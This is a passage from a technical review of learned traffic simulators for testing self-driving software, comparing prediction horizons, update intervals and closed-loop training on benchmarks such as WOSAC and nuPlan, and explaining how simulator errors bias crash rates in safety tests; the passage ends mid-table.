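*ForSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in how reinforcement learning tests candidate trajectories. The traffic model proposes several trajectories for a car, and training has to find out how each would turn out. RIFT, the framework ForSim builds on, followed each trajectory in an imagined future where other cars responded only at the first step. ForSim instead predicts everyone's motion again at every step. The car then follows whichever new trajectory is closest to its original one, so it keeps to a planned lane change, for example, even if the details shift. Training compares the outcomes using a reward, without a recorded future.

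In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, collisions per kilometre fell from 6.83 with RIFT to 3.95 with ForSim. The size of the improvement is uncertain because results varied widely across each method's three runs, with a spread of 2.62 for RIFT and 1.57 for ForSim. Predicting the other cars repeatedly mainly helped keep traffic on the road. A version that predicted them only once had slightly fewer collisions (3.41) but almost seven times the off-road rate.

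Yadav and colleagues do nearly the opposite of what the objection recommends. In their unguided rollouts, the model picks the candidate trajectory nearest the recording at the start, follows it even if it departs from the recording, and still trains toward the original recording after every update. The updates are independent, without TrafficSim's backward link. When the model updated its prediction every half second, the training reduced collisions by up to 35% and off-road driving by up to 67% across three datasets. The training made little difference when the model carried out one six-second prediction in full, as one would expect if it teaches recovery. Sudden changes in acceleration also became rarer, so training toward the recording did not force violent corrections.

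This result differs from the CAT-K experiments, where free rollouts did damage, probably because Yadav and colleagues trained only the ego vehicle, replayed all other traffic, and began each rollout with the recorded manoeuvre. The car could drift, but it was usually still performing that manoeuvre. The planning experiment of Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this, since fully free rollouts reduced the ego vehicle's collisions, though they also increased off-road driving. The recording appears to be an adequate target when the car has only drifted from it, but a bad one when the car is performing a different manoeuvre.

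### The price in variety

A simulator can look more realistic by sticking to the most common behaviour. To check for this, Hwang and colleagues measure how far apart the rollouts of a scene are from each other, without reference to the recording. On a sample of validation scenes they found:

| Model | Realism score | Diversity | Change from its starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.7807 | 0.1655 | – |
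| SMART with CAT-K | 0.7842 | 0.1491 | −10% |
| SMART with RLFTSim | 0.7848 | 0.1510 | −9% |
| Flow-ERD before distillation | 0.7836 | 0.1858 | – |
| Flow-ERD, β = 1 | 0.7876 | 0.1684 | −9% |
| Flow-ERD, β = 0.99 | 0.7869 | 0.1828 | −2% |

Some of the lost variety may have been bad driving. Cars that drift off the road in different directions also count as diverse, and the highest diversity in the study, 0.2046, came from a version of the model that let cars slide sideways. When the study repeated the measurement for Flow-ERD without the contributions of vehicles that collided or crossed the road edge, most of the diversity gained by lowering β remained. The study did not do this for CAT-K or RLFTSim, so it is unknown how much of their lost variety was bad driving. For R1Sim and ForSim, the evidence on variety consists mostly of examples.

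### Leading scores in late 2026

Flow-ERD had the highest published score on the 2025 version of WOSAC in October 2026. Hwang and colleagues give these results for the test scenes:

| Model | Training on its own rollouts | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-ERD | Distillation | 0.7878 |
| DecompGAIL | Against a network that tries to tell simulated from recorded driving | 0.7864 |
| SMART-R1 | Reinforcement learning on the realism score | 0.7858 |
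| RLFTSim | Reinforcement learning on the realism score | 0.7857 |
| TrajTok | None | 0.7852 |
| RoaD | On sampled rollouts that stayed near the recording | 0.7847 |
| CAT-K | On guided rollouts | 0.7846 |
| SMART | None | 0.7814 |

The top four models were all trained on their own rollouts, but TrajTok scored higher than CAT-K with only a better set of tokens. UniMM, which was also trained on closed-loop samples, scored 0.7829. Ahmadi and colleagues report a standard error of about 0.0003 on the validation scenes, so the order of SMART-R1 and RLFTSim, or of RoaD and CAT-K, is not meaningful.

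Models outside this group score much lower. CNeVA, the controllable simulator in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), scored 0.7145 without training on its own rollouts. The paper attributes the gap, which is mostly in collisions and road departures, to accumulated error. Accumulated error can't be the whole explanation, because SMART isn't trained on its own rollouts either and scores 0.7814.

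*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes agents that learn mainly by driving among copies of themselves, with a small amount of recorded driving to keep them human-like. They scored lower on WOSAC than a SMART model fine-tuned with CAT-K (0.725 against 0.755), but they collided less often and completed more of their driving tasks.

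## What experiments show about horizon, update interval and training data

The leading simulators differ in how far ahead they predict and how they represent motion, as well as in their training. Flow-ERD predicts two seconds of continuous motion per call, while SMART predicts half a second of motion as a token. A leaderboard can't show which difference produced a higher score. A few experiments vary the prediction horizon, the update interval or the training data separately, and their results explain much of the gap between step-by-step and whole-trajectory prediction.

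### One range of settings

The update interval can be any length up to the prediction horizon. With τ for the update interval and T for the length of the rollout, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UniMM*, write the probability of a rollout as

p(rollout | start) = Πₜ p(motion from t to t + τ | everything up to t), for t = 0, τ, 2τ, …, T − τ

The prediction horizon doesn't appear in this formula, because the simulator discards whatever the model predicts beyond the first τ seconds. A pure step-by-step model sets both the horizon and the interval to one short step. A pure whole-trajectory simulator sets both to the full eight seconds. Many real systems lie somewhere in between:

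| Simulator | Prediction horizon | Update interval | Share of each prediction carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajeglish | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 100% |
| SMART | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 100% |
| MVTA | 1 s | 0.1 s | 10% |
| UniMM, best version | 4 s | 0.5 s | 12.5% |
| Wayformer in WOSAC | 8 s by design | 0.5 s | 6% |
| MTR+++ | 2 s | 2 s | 100% |
| Joint-MultiPath++ | 8 s | 8 s | 100% |

Predicted motion that the simulator discards can still be useful in training, because it counts in the loss and the network therefore has to learn where a car is heading as well as how it moves next. *Multiverse Transformer*, the report on MVTA, attributes more varied candidates and less compounding error to the longer horizon, but doesn't include a run without the longer horizon.

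### More frequent updates made Wayformer worse

Montali and colleagues ran a Wayformer model trained in open loop on WOSAC with different update intervals. Every agent followed its most probable trajectory until the next update, and the team submitted the same rollout 32 times for each scene. The model scored 0.575 with an update every half second and 0.338 with an update every tenth of a second.

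These are the results for that model and some of the 2023 entries, on the version of the score corrected in December 2023:

| Simulator | Training | Update interval | Collision feature | Off-road feature | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and heading | None | – | 0.345 | 0.455 | 0.287 |
| Wayformer, most probable path | Open loop | 0.1 s | 0.449 | 0.305 | 0.338 |
| Wayformer, sampled paths | Open loop | 0.1 s | 0.635 | 0.413 | 0.421 |
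| Collision Avoidance Detour | Open loop | 8 s | 0.568 | 0.834 | 0.531 |
| Joint-MultiPath++ | Open loop | 8 s | 0.567 | 0.682 | 0.533 |
| Wayformer, most probable path | Open loop | 0.5 s | 0.870 | 0.866 | 0.575 |
| MTR+++ | Open loop | 2 s | 0.861 | 0.895 | 0.608 |
| MVTA | Closed loop, by its developers' account | 0.1 s | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.636 |

Collisions and road departures account for about three quarters of Wayformer's drop in score. With updates every tenth of a second, it scored worse on the off-road feature than cars that kept their speed and heading. Sampling among the candidates raised the score, but not to the level of the version with half-second updates. Montali and colleagues also tried other intervals, up to 1.1 seconds, and found that the score fell smoothly as updates became more frequent.

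More frequent updates give the model more recent information, but they also allow more errors to compound. This partly explains the result, since an eight-second rollout takes 80 model calls at the shorter interval and only 16 at the longer one.

Small errors also distort a car's apparent speed more when the interval is short. Suppose a predicted trajectory starts 5 centimetres too far forward. The car's average speed is then too high by 0.1 metres per second if the simulator carries out half a second of the trajectory, but by 0.5 metres per second if it carries out only a tenth of a second. The model receives this motion as history at the next call and may extrapolate from it. Wayformer's training put little weight on errors in the first tenth of a second, because its loss covered all eight seconds. The recorded histories it was trained on also contained no such jumps.

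The two entries that predicted all eight seconds at once never received their own output as input, but they scored only about 0.53. Individual motion looked realistic in Joint-MultiPath++, which scored 0.434 on speed against 0.439 for MVTA. About nine tenths of the gap between the two models came from collisions and road departures. The original 2023 scoring hid this weakness by giving Joint-MultiPath++ and MTR+++ nearly equal collision scores. With the corrected collision check, they score 0.567 and 0.861, respectively.

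This result doesn't prove that predicting a whole future must produce collisions. SceneDiffuser, which generates the whole scene jointly, scored best when it followed a single eight-second prediction to the end. Joint-MultiPath++ also used an older type of network than the other entries. Its map input included only the closest lanes, which could by itself explain some of the road departures.

### Why MVTA could update ten times a second

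MVTA, which builds on MTR, is also a trajectory predictor. It produces 64 candidate trajectories for each agent, each only one second long. Its decoder has ten layers, and each layer moves the simulation forward by a tenth of a second and makes a new prediction. The training loss covers the predictions from all ten layers, so the network learns to make repeated short moves, as it does in simulation.

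Two other features of MVTA probably help. It adds simulated motion to a growing history instead of keeping only the last 1.1 seconds, so a single odd step makes up less of the input. To prepare the network for this, its developers split each training clip into history and future at a random point. MVTA also samples among its most probable candidates only at intervals and otherwise follows the most probable one, because its developers found that sampling too freely could cause unrealistic motion and drift.

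MVTA's lead over Wayformer is weaker evidence for closed-loop training than it looks. Montali and colleagues credit closed-loop training for MVTA's success, noting that MVTA was the only 2023 method to use it. But collisions and road departures account for only about a tenth of the gap between MVTA and the Wayformer that updated every half second. Most of the rest comes from features such as speed and acceleration, on which 32 identical rollouts score badly. Montali and colleagues report that 32 different Wayformer rollouts scored 11% better than 32 identical ones. If the same gain applies to the version with half-second updates, it would score about 0.64, level with MVTA, without closed-loop training.

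Researchers also disagree about whether MVTA's training was closed loop. Lin and colleagues list MVTE, the entry that combined three versions of MVTA, as trained without closed-loop samples. They argue that "closed-loop training" in models of this kind mostly refers to a decoder that runs step by step, while the training samples still come from the recording. Although the 2023 results show that MVTA worked well with ten updates a second, nobody has published its score at a slower rate, so the frequent updates may still have hurt its performance.

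*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) provides a cleaner test because it keeps the network the same and changes only the training. The network predicts six seconds of the ego vehicle's motion. The version trained in open loop got worse when it updated more often than every 2 seconds, while the version trained partly on its own rollouts did best with an update every second. At high update rates, training partly on rollouts reduced collisions by up to 27.0% on the nuScenes dataset and by up to 79.5% at busy intersections in the DeepScenario dataset. The tests used replayed traffic, so they measure how well the ego vehicle stays on a safe path, not how well simulated drivers react.

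In their related experiments, Yadav and colleagues explain why updates during training should not be too frequent. The model has to run long enough to build up some error, but the recording must still contain enough of the future to serve as a target. With a six-second recording and an update every two seconds, each training example gives one ordinary prediction with six seconds of target, and two more from drifted positions with four and two seconds. Updating every half second would require 11 extra predictions instead of two, so training would need much more computation, and many of those predictions would start from positions that had barely drifted.

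### Waymax and the choice of output

In *Waymax*, Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) arrived at the same update interval as Montali and colleagues in a different setting. They used Wayformer to drive the ego vehicle among IDM cars in Waymo's open simulator, also called Waymax. Less frequent predictions worked better, so they predicted and carried out five steps, or half a second, at a time. The car still collided in 10.68% of scenes and left the road in 7.89%.

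However, frequent updates don't always make a model trained in open loop perform badly. Another model in the same study used Wayformer's encoder but chose one action for each tenth of a second from a fixed list of accelerations and steering angles. It trained only on recorded driving, yet it collided in 4.59% of scenes and left the road in 1.11%. Fu and colleagues think it did better because they had trained it specifically for the driving task, whereas they had adapted Wayformer from forecasting. The type of output also mattered. A version with continuous acceleration and steering collided in 11.20% of scenes and left the road in 13.59%, although its results varied widely between training runs.

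### Realism and reactions favour different intervals

A long update interval does little harm in WOSAC, because the simulation includes no outside software that could act unexpectedly. The 2023 results may therefore favor slow updates partly because of how WOSAC is set up.

ReactSim-Bench tests how simulated agents respond to an ego vehicle that the traffic model doesn't control. Zhang and colleagues found there that updating more often than once a second generally improved reactions, although it could also increase accumulated error. A benchmark without an independent ego vehicle mainly measures the added error.

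For the 2024 challenge, Waymo reduced the required rate of model calls from ten per second to one. This allowed models that update less often, such as SMART, whose half-second steps would have broken the original rule.

### Tokens and trajectories as one family

Lin and colleagues, of Zhejiang University and the company Horizon Robotics, carried out the most systematic comparison of the two designs. They kept the update interval at half a second throughout, so neither design had an advantage in how quickly its agents could react. They then treated token models and trajectory predictors as versions of a single formula:

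p(Y | X) = Σₖ q(k | X) × m(Y | k, X)

X is the scene so far, Y is an agent's future path, q is the probability of candidate k, and m is the distribution of paths if the agent follows candidate k. In Wayformer, m is a bell curve around a path that the network predicts. In a token model, m puts all its probability on one fixed path, the token, so the network only has to learn q. A token model is therefore a mixture with thousands of candidates, each a fixed path over a short horizon.

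Within this family, the team could change one thing at a time:

- the prediction horizon
- the number of candidates
- whether each candidate has an anchor, which is a fixed path that decides when that candidate counts as the winner in training
- whether the network adjusts the anchor to the scene or uses it unchanged, as a token
- whether the training histories come straight from the recording or contain simulated motion

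Each model had about 4 million parameters. For these exploratory tests, Lin and colleagues trained on a fifth of Waymo's training scenes and scored each model on only 150 validation scenes, so small differences may be due to chance. The sample seems representative, though. When they retrained four of the models on all the training scenes and scored them on the full validation set, the scores changed by at most 0.003 and their ranking stayed the same.

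### The best horizon was two to four seconds

The first experiment used recorded histories only. The realism scores for four of the six models were:

| Candidates | 0.5 s horizon | 2 s | 4 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 without anchors | 0.6948 | 0.7385 | 0.7409 | 0.7347 |
| 16 without anchors | 0.6269 | 0.7266 | 0.7343 | 0.7361 |
| 64 with anchors | 0.7097 | 0.7431 | 0.7388 | 0.7364 |
| 2,048 with anchors | 0.7361 | 0.7537 | 0.7570 | 0.7489 |

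Lengthening the prediction horizon from half a second to two seconds improved all six models, even though the simulator carried out only the first half second of each prediction. Beyond two seconds, the differences were small, and five of the six models did worse at eight seconds than at their best horizon. Lin and colleagues suggest that a very long horizon shifts training toward motion far in the future. With an eight-second horizon, the simulator never carries out 15/16 of the predicted motion that the loss covers.

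The half-second models with anchors may have been at a disadvantage because the team made one set of eight-second anchors and cut them short for the shorter horizons. Trajectories that are far apart after eight seconds can start almost identically, so the cut anchors may cover half a second of driving poorly. But the models without anchors gained at least as much from a longer horizon, so poor anchors can't fully explain the gain.

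More candidates helped only the models with anchors. Without anchors, the best of 16 candidates was usually closer to the recording than the best of three, but the network was worse at identifying it. In a forecasting test, the 16-candidate model's six most probable paths had a larger minADE than the 3-candidate model's three (0.837 metres against 0.812). Anchors make this choice easier because they stay the same throughout training. They also reduce computation because the network can score all the anchors at once and then work out a detailed path only for the one it picks. Going from 64 anchors to 2,048 raised the computation per scene by less than 1%, while a model with 64 candidates and no anchors ran out of memory in training.

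### Token models already train on small corrections

In the second experiment, Lin and colleagues changed the training histories. They build a closed-loop sample as follows:

1. Start from the recorded scene.
2. Find the candidate that best matches the agent's recorded motion over the next stretch of time.
3. Move the agent along that candidate's path for half a second. If the path is too far from the recording, use the recorded motion instead.
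4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from the new position.
5. Train the network to predict the recorded future from the resulting history.

Lin and colleagues point out that token models already train on a kind of closed-loop sample. When Trajeglish turns a recorded path into tokens, each token leaves a small rounding error in the history, and the next target corrects it. SMART also counts as trained on closed-loop samples in this sense, although it doesn't train on rollouts generated by its own network.

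To see how much this matters, the team trained models with 2,048 anchors and a half-second horizon, with and without such samples:

| Output | Recorded histories | Closed-loop samples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tokens | 0.6666 | 0.7591 |
| Anchors adjusted by the network | 0.7361 | 0.7674 |

Without closed-loop samples, the token model was far worse than the trajectory predictors. The usual advantage of token models therefore seems to depend on how developers prepare the training data.

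The gain of 0.0925 for tokens probably overstates how much closed-loop samples help in general. A token model trained on plain recorded histories learns to round each step separately, and nothing corrects the rounding error that accumulates in simulation. A network that adjusts its anchors starts with much less rounding error, and it gained only 0.0313.

### How a long horizon can spoil the samples

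Since both longer horizons and closed-loop samples helped, Lin and colleagues tried to combine them, but their first attempt made the models worse.

A model with a four-second horizon might have to predict the hatchback's motion from second 2.0 to second 6.0. In the recording, the hatchback holds its speed until second 4.0 and then brakes. The last half second of the history, from 1.5 to 2.0, comes from step 2 of the procedure above. If that step compares candidates with the recording over the full four-second horizon, from 1.5 to 5.5, it picks a candidate that brakes at second 4.0, but the simulator carries out only the first half second of that candidate.

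Candidates that brake later in the trajectory may also start slightly slower than the others. If so, the history contains a clue to braking that hasn't started yet, and the network can learn to rely on it. Lin and colleagues call this shortcut learning. In a real rollout there is no recorded future to select the candidate, so the clue is missing. Their results fit this explanation. Scores for motion features improved, but scores for interaction features fell from 0.8072 to 0.7828 for the model with anchors and from 0.8047 to 0.7753 for the model without.

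Comparing candidates over only the half second that the simulator will carry out, from second 1.5 to second 2.0, removes the clue but introduces a mismatch. Suppose candidate A matches the recording almost exactly for half a second and then keeps going, while candidate B starts slightly off but brakes at second 4.0. The history now follows A, but the training loss still compares candidates over four seconds and trains the network to favor B. In simulation, the network picks B and reaches positions that its training histories didn't cover. Lin and colleagues compare this to the off-policy problem in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on data from a policy that behaves differently from its own.

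Their solution is to choose the winning candidate in the loss over half a second as well, while still training its path on the full four seconds. The table gives the periods for this example and the resulting scores:

| Version | History from 1.5 to 2.0 s chosen to match | Winner in the loss chosen to match | 6 candidates, no anchors | 2,048 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded histories | – | 2.0 to 6.0 s | 0.7409 | 0.7570 |
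| First attempt | 1.5 to 5.5 s | 2.0 to 6.0 s | 0.7376 | 0.7475 |
| Clue removed | 1.5 to 2.0 s | 2.0 to 6.0 s | 0.7624 | 0.7504 |
| Both over half a second | 1.5 to 2.0 s | 2.0 to 2.5 s | 0.7583 | 0.7666 |

The mismatch hurt the model with anchors much more, because it depends more on choosing the right candidate. The model without anchors did slightly better when the loss still compared whole four-second paths.

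Lin and colleagues tried to shorten training by moving agents along the fixed anchors in step 3 instead of running the network to get an adjusted path. Training time fell from about 46 hours to 16, and the score rose slightly from 0.7666 to 0.7686, the best in these tests.

As a result, the training histories for the best model contain none of the network's own predictions. This seems to conflict with the CAT-K experiments, in which deviations unrelated to the model's predictions didn't help. But CAT-K started from a SMART model that had already trained on token rounding errors, while the comparison here started from plain recordings. A small amount of deviation and correction may provide most of the benefit, and using mistakes the network is likely to make may add to it.

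### What remains of the horizon effect

A longer horizon mattered less once the model with anchors trained on closed-loop samples:

| Model | Training histories | 0.5 s horizon | 4 s horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 anchors | Recorded | 0.7361 | 0.7570 | 0.0209 |
| 2,048 anchors | Closed-loop samples | 0.7674 | 0.7686 | 0.0012 |
| 6 candidates, no anchors | Recorded | 0.6948 | 0.7409 | 0.0461 |
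| 6 candidates, no anchors | Closed-loop samples | 0.7404 | 0.7624 | 0.0220 |

For the model with anchors, either remedy largely removes the need for the other, which makes sense if both mainly help the car return to a sensible course after a small error. The model with six free candidates still needed the longer horizon, perhaps because half a second of motion is too short to give its candidates distinct roles.

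Lin and colleagues then trained four versions on all of Waymo's training scenes and submitted them to the 2024 version of WOSAC. Their test results, with those of some earlier models, were:

| Model | Horizon | Realism score | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniMM, 2,048 anchors, adjusted | 4 s | 0.7684 | 1.295 m |
| UniMM, 2,048 anchors, adjusted | 0.5 s | 0.7675 | 1.330 m |
| UniMM, 6 candidates, no anchors | 4 s | 0.7628 | 1.315 m |
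| UniMM, 2,048 tokens | 0.5 s | 0.7621 | 1.338 m |
| SMART, 101 million parameters | 0.5 s | 0.7614 | 1.373 m |
| SMART, 7 million parameters | 0.5 s | 0.7591 | 1.406 m |
| BehaviorGPT | 1 s | 0.7473 | 1.415 m |
| MVTE | 1 s | 0.7302 | 1.677 m |

A model that predicts six four-second trajectories scored almost the same as one that picks from 2,048 half-second tokens. BehaviorGPT and MVTE, the two trajectory predictors that Lin and colleagues list as trained without closed-loop samples, scored much lower. The best model's scores at half a second and four seconds differ by only 0.0009. CAT-K's 0.7702, from a token model with a half-second horizon, is higher than any of these on the same version of the score.

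None of these scores measures how agents react to outside software. Lin and colleagues did connect UniMM to another simulator, MetaDrive, where separate software drove the ego vehicle in 100 scenes. Replacing IDM traffic with UniMM traffic raised collisions from 3% to 6% of scenes when IDM drove the ego vehicle, and from 10% to 16% when a reinforcement learning policy drove it. UniMM's cars drove faster and sometimes overtook, which may explain the rise. But the team ran only one version of UniMM in MetaDrive, so the test doesn't show whether horizon or training data affects how agents react.

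One comparison outside Waymo's data favours whole-trajectory prediction. In *Beyond Self-Play*, Zhang and colleagues ran Wayformer, which predicts whole trajectories, and MotionLM, which predicts step by step, in a SUMO simulation of a Californian road network with nearly 300 vehicles at a time. Wayformer had 0.00482 collisions per kilometre and MotionLM 0.00619, but MotionLM's cars drove 7% faster. The paper gives no margin of error and uses both models only as baselines for its own method. The two models differ in architecture and output as well as horizon, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of any one of these.

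### Keeping the order of time without feeding states back

All the simulators above either feed their own output back at every update or predict a whole trajectory without updates. *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a partial alternative for robot planning. Its model receives the recent past and a list of planned actions, and predicts the next ten states in one pass. A causal mask keeps the future steps in order, and each step's representation draws on those of earlier steps. The network turns these representations into predicted states only at the end, so no predicted state becomes an input within those ten steps.

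Feng and colleagues prove that this gives up nothing in principle when predictions are deterministic. Suppose a step-by-step model f predicts state z₁ from the present state z₀ and action a₀, and then z₂ from z₁ and action a₁. Substituting the first prediction into the second gives

z₂ = f(z₁, a₁) = f(f(z₀, a₀), a₁)

The right-hand side contains only the present state and the actions, so a parallel model could learn to compute z₂ directly from those. In the step-by-step model, an error in z₁ changes z₂ and every later state. In the parallel model, an error made in converting the internal representation into z₁ doesn't affect z₂, but errors in the internal representations can still spread to later steps.

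The model had a lower prediction error than the step-by-step baseline on all four simulated control tasks tested: moving between two rooms, reaching with a jointed arm, pushing a T-shaped block and handling a cube with a robot arm. On the block-pushing task, its mean squared error over 15 steps was 0.095, compared with 0.185 for the baseline. Planning was also 3.3 times as fast on average.

To predict more than ten steps, the model has to run again from its own predictions, and training on them becomes important. Over 30 steps of block pushing, the error was 0.191 with such training and 0.239 without it. A simpler parallel model, in which future steps don't exchange information, had an error of 0.209, so the new design was better only when it trained on its own predictions.

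Feng and colleagues have not tested the design on traffic, which would be harder for two reasons. First, their model predicts one future for a given list of actions, while a traffic simulator needs a distribution over many futures. Second, their model must be given the actions in advance. In a safety test, the ego vehicle's next actions aren't available in advance, so the traffic model would still have to run again after each update interval, with its own earlier output in the history.

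## What simulator errors do to safety tests

A developer testing driving software needs its crashes in simulation to match the ones it would have on the road. A false alarm is a simulated crash that wouldn't have happened among real drivers. A missed danger occurs when the software drives badly but avoids a crash because of how the simulated traffic responds, for example by making room when a human driver wouldn't.

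Both errors distort the measured crash rate:

measured rate = (1 − m) × r + f

where r is the rate at which the software would crash in real traffic, m is the share of those crashes that the simulation misses, and f is the rate of false alarms. Suppose the software would crash in 10 of 10,000 encounters, the simulation misses three of those crashes, and 1% of runs produce a false alarm. The test then shows about 107 crashes, of which 7 are real. If the next release halves the real crash rate, the count falls to about 104. Chance alone moves such a count by about 10, so the test can't detect the improvement.

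### A false alarm

A step-by-step model can cause false alarms, most obviously through drift. Suppose the ego vehicle and the hatchback drive side by side at 15 metres per second, each in the centre of a lane 3.5 metres wide. Both are 1.8 metres wide, which leaves 1.7 metres between them. An error turns the hatchback one degree towards the ego vehicle, and the model doesn't correct it. The hatchback moves 26 centimetres sideways every second and hits the ego vehicle after 6.5 seconds. The ego vehicle's software didn't cause the collision, although better software might have moved away.

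Simulated drivers that can't react cause false alarms once the self-driving software departs from the recorded drive. Li and colleagues ran four driving systems through 656 pairs of episodes. In one episode of each pair, the other cars replayed their recorded motion. In the other, they followed their recorded routes but braked for anything in the way, using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). A collision counted as the ego vehicle's fault unless that vehicle was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

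| Episodes with a collision | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Not the ego vehicle's fault | 195 | 9 |
| The ego vehicle's fault | 113 | 139 |

Under replay, 98% of the collisions that were not the ego vehicle's fault were rear-end crashes, and only 6% followed hard braking by the ego vehicle. Slowing down a little more than the recorded driver was usually enough to cause a crash. The claim that replay undercounts at-fault collisions is based on a rise small enough to be due to chance.

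Sorting crashes by fault helps only partly. This rule would count the drifting hatchback's crash against the software, because the ego vehicle was moving and the impact came from the side. It would also not count a crash in which the software brakes for no reason and the ego vehicle is hit from behind.

*nuPlan-R* gives a more direct comparison of traffic with and without updates. The same planner drove the ego vehicle for eight seconds among different kinds of traffic:

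| Traffic | Collisions with the ego vehicle | Other vehicles leaving the road |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 1.53% | 4.36% |
| IDM | 2.33% | 0% |
| Diffusion model, whole future at once | 8.92% | 10.18% |
| Nexus, a diffusion model with updates | 1.75% | 5.53% |
| *nuPlan-R*'s own version of Nexus | 1.45% | 4.79% |

*nuPlan-R* attributes the 8.92% collision rate to the whole-future model's lack of updates. That can't be the whole explanation, because replayed cars don't react either, and they hit the ego vehicle in only 1.53% of cases. Replayed cars move in a way that fitted the recorded ego vehicle's path, and a planner that imitates human drivers probably stays near that path. The whole-future model generates new paths and doesn't update them, and its vehicles also leave the road about twice as often as those of the other learned models. Bad predictions therefore probably cause some of the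 extra crashes.

### A missed danger

Suppose the ego vehicle merges at 12 metres per second, 8 metres ahead of a hatchback travelling at 18 metres per second. An attentive hatchback driver starts braking 0.8 seconds after the ego vehicle crosses the line, at 4 metres per second squared. The gap is then 3.2 metres, but the driver needs 4.5 metres to slow to the ego vehicle's speed without a collision.

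| Hatchback's driver | Starts braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive human | 0.8 s after the ego vehicle crosses the line | Hits the ego vehicle at a relative speed of about 3 m/s |
| Simulated, no reaction time | As the ego vehicle crosses the line | Gap never falls below 3.5 m |
| Simulated, anticipates the merge | 1 s before the ego vehicle crosses the line | Gap never falls below 9.5 m |

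In the last two rows, the software passes the test even though the merge is dangerous. The case in the second row can occur with IDM, whose standard formula has no reaction time. The case in the third can occur when the traffic model receives the ego vehicle's planned path, or when one model generates both vehicles together.

A hatchback with a fixed future would hit the ego vehicle here, which happens to be the correct result. It would also hit an ego vehicle that merged 12 metres ahead, although the attentive driver needs only 9.3 metres in total to avoid a collision. In other scenes, a fixed future makes the software look safer than it is. If the recorded driver slowed down to let a human-driven car in, the replayed hatchback leaves the same gap for software that hesitates for two seconds, whereas a real driver might have stopped waiting and closed the gap.

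*CaFe* (2026) studies anticipation in simulators that accept instructions, such as telling one vehicle to cut in ahead of another. Surrounding agents may respond to the manoeuvre before they could have seen it, a problem the paper calls intent leakage. Standard evaluation does not detect this, because a simulator that leaks the plan may still reproduce the recorded response. *CaFe* tests for leakage with pairs of runs in which the other agents observe exactly the same motion by the instructed vehicle. Any difference in their responses, however small, must then come from leaked information. A similar check should work for an ego vehicle, by changing its plan while keeping its motion so far and the simulator's random numbers the same.

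In practice, the two kinds of error are harder to tell apart. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) show a planner called CaRL changing lanes suddenly inside a junction, where a car driven by SMART hits it. They argue that passive IDM traffic can hide such weaknesses. But their version of SMART updates every half second and always makes the most probable move, so it may respond badly to a rare manoeuvre that an alert human would have handled. The crash could be a real danger that IDM traffic doesn't expose or a false alarm caused by SMART, and there is no recording of a human driver in the same position to compare it with.

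### What the realism score leaves out

A high WOSAC realism score doesn't rule out any of these errors, because entrants controlled the ego vehicle themselves. Montali and colleagues warn against removing simulated futures that contain collisions. In the merging example, doing so would leave only futures in which the hatchback brakes early or the ego vehicle waits.

They argue more broadly that methods that minimise collisions can remove rare but realistic events. Real traffic includes distracted drivers, and a poor planner should sometimes crash into them. The Waymo recordings contain few such events, so reproducing them does little to improve a simulator's score.

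The score also treats time steps as independent. Suppose the car ahead of the hatchback slows for two seconds and speeds up again, and the recorded hatchback does the same one second later. A simulated hatchback slows and speeds up in the same way, but one second before the car ahead. Its speed and acceleration get the same score as the recorded hatchback's, because the order of events doesn't affect the score. The features for distance and time to collision may change slightly because the gap is wider. No feature measures whether the hatchback braked before or after the car ahead, which is what distinguishes a leak from a reaction.

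The score can also penalise good driving. In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) describe a scene in which the recorded car turned into a car park and their simulated car drove straight on. The simulated car never left the road, but it got a low map score because it didn't match the recording. They also note that when sensor noise makes a recorded car appear to collide or leave the road, simulators score higher if they repeat the error.

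Schofield and colleagues question which agents the challenge evaluates. They propose separately evaluating causal agents, those whose presence directly affects what the ego vehicle does. This seems right for safety tests, since simulating a distant car well is little evidence that the simulator will correctly predict whether a nearby car brakes.

Ranking simulators by displacement error doesn't solve these problems and adds another. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance from the recording over all 32 rollouts, while minADE is the distance for the closest rollout only. Suppose that 60% of drivers in some situation brake and 40% change lanes, and that a rollout is 1 metre from the recording if it contains the same manoeuvre and 5 metres if it doesn't.

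| Simulated drivers | Expected ADE | Expected minADE |
|---|---|---|
| Always brake | 2.60 m | 2.60 m |
| Brake 60% of the time, change lanes 40% | 2.92 m | about 1 m |

The simulator whose drivers never change lanes has the better ADE, but the second simulator has the better realism score because the first gives almost no probability to 40% of what real drivers do. In the 2023 results, MVTA had a better realism score than MTR+++, although its ADE was nearly twice as large (3.925 metres against 2.125) and its minADE was also worse. Montali and colleagues found that entries with a lower minADE tended to have a higher realism score, but they found no such pattern for ADE.

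### The same software in different traffic

The clearest evidence that traffic models affect test results comes from nuPlan, a benchmark for planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes nuPlan's two standard kinds of traffic, log replay and IDM. Hagedorn and colleagues added a third by training a 7-million-parameter SMART model on nuPlan's recordings. They then ran 14 planners and baselines through 15-second scenarios, scoring each run from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort. A crash that is the planner's fault reduces the run's score to zero.

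On the standard set of 1,090 scenarios, almost every score fell when SMART replaced IDM. Planners that imitate human drivers lost 5.2 points on average, and rule-based planners lost 2.0. On a harder set of 280 scenarios, the rule-based planners lost more, 4.5 points compared with 2.8 for the imitation planners. Some scores rose in certain situations, such as lane changes and turns, because SMART's simulated drivers, unlike IDM's, react to cars in neighbouring lanes.

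*nuPlan-R* tested some of the same planners on the hard set with its own learned traffic. The two studies nearly agree on the scores in IDM traffic, so their results in learned traffic should be comparable:

| Driver of the ego vehicle | IDM traffic, both studies | *nuPlan-R*'s learned traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 69 | 86 | 64 |
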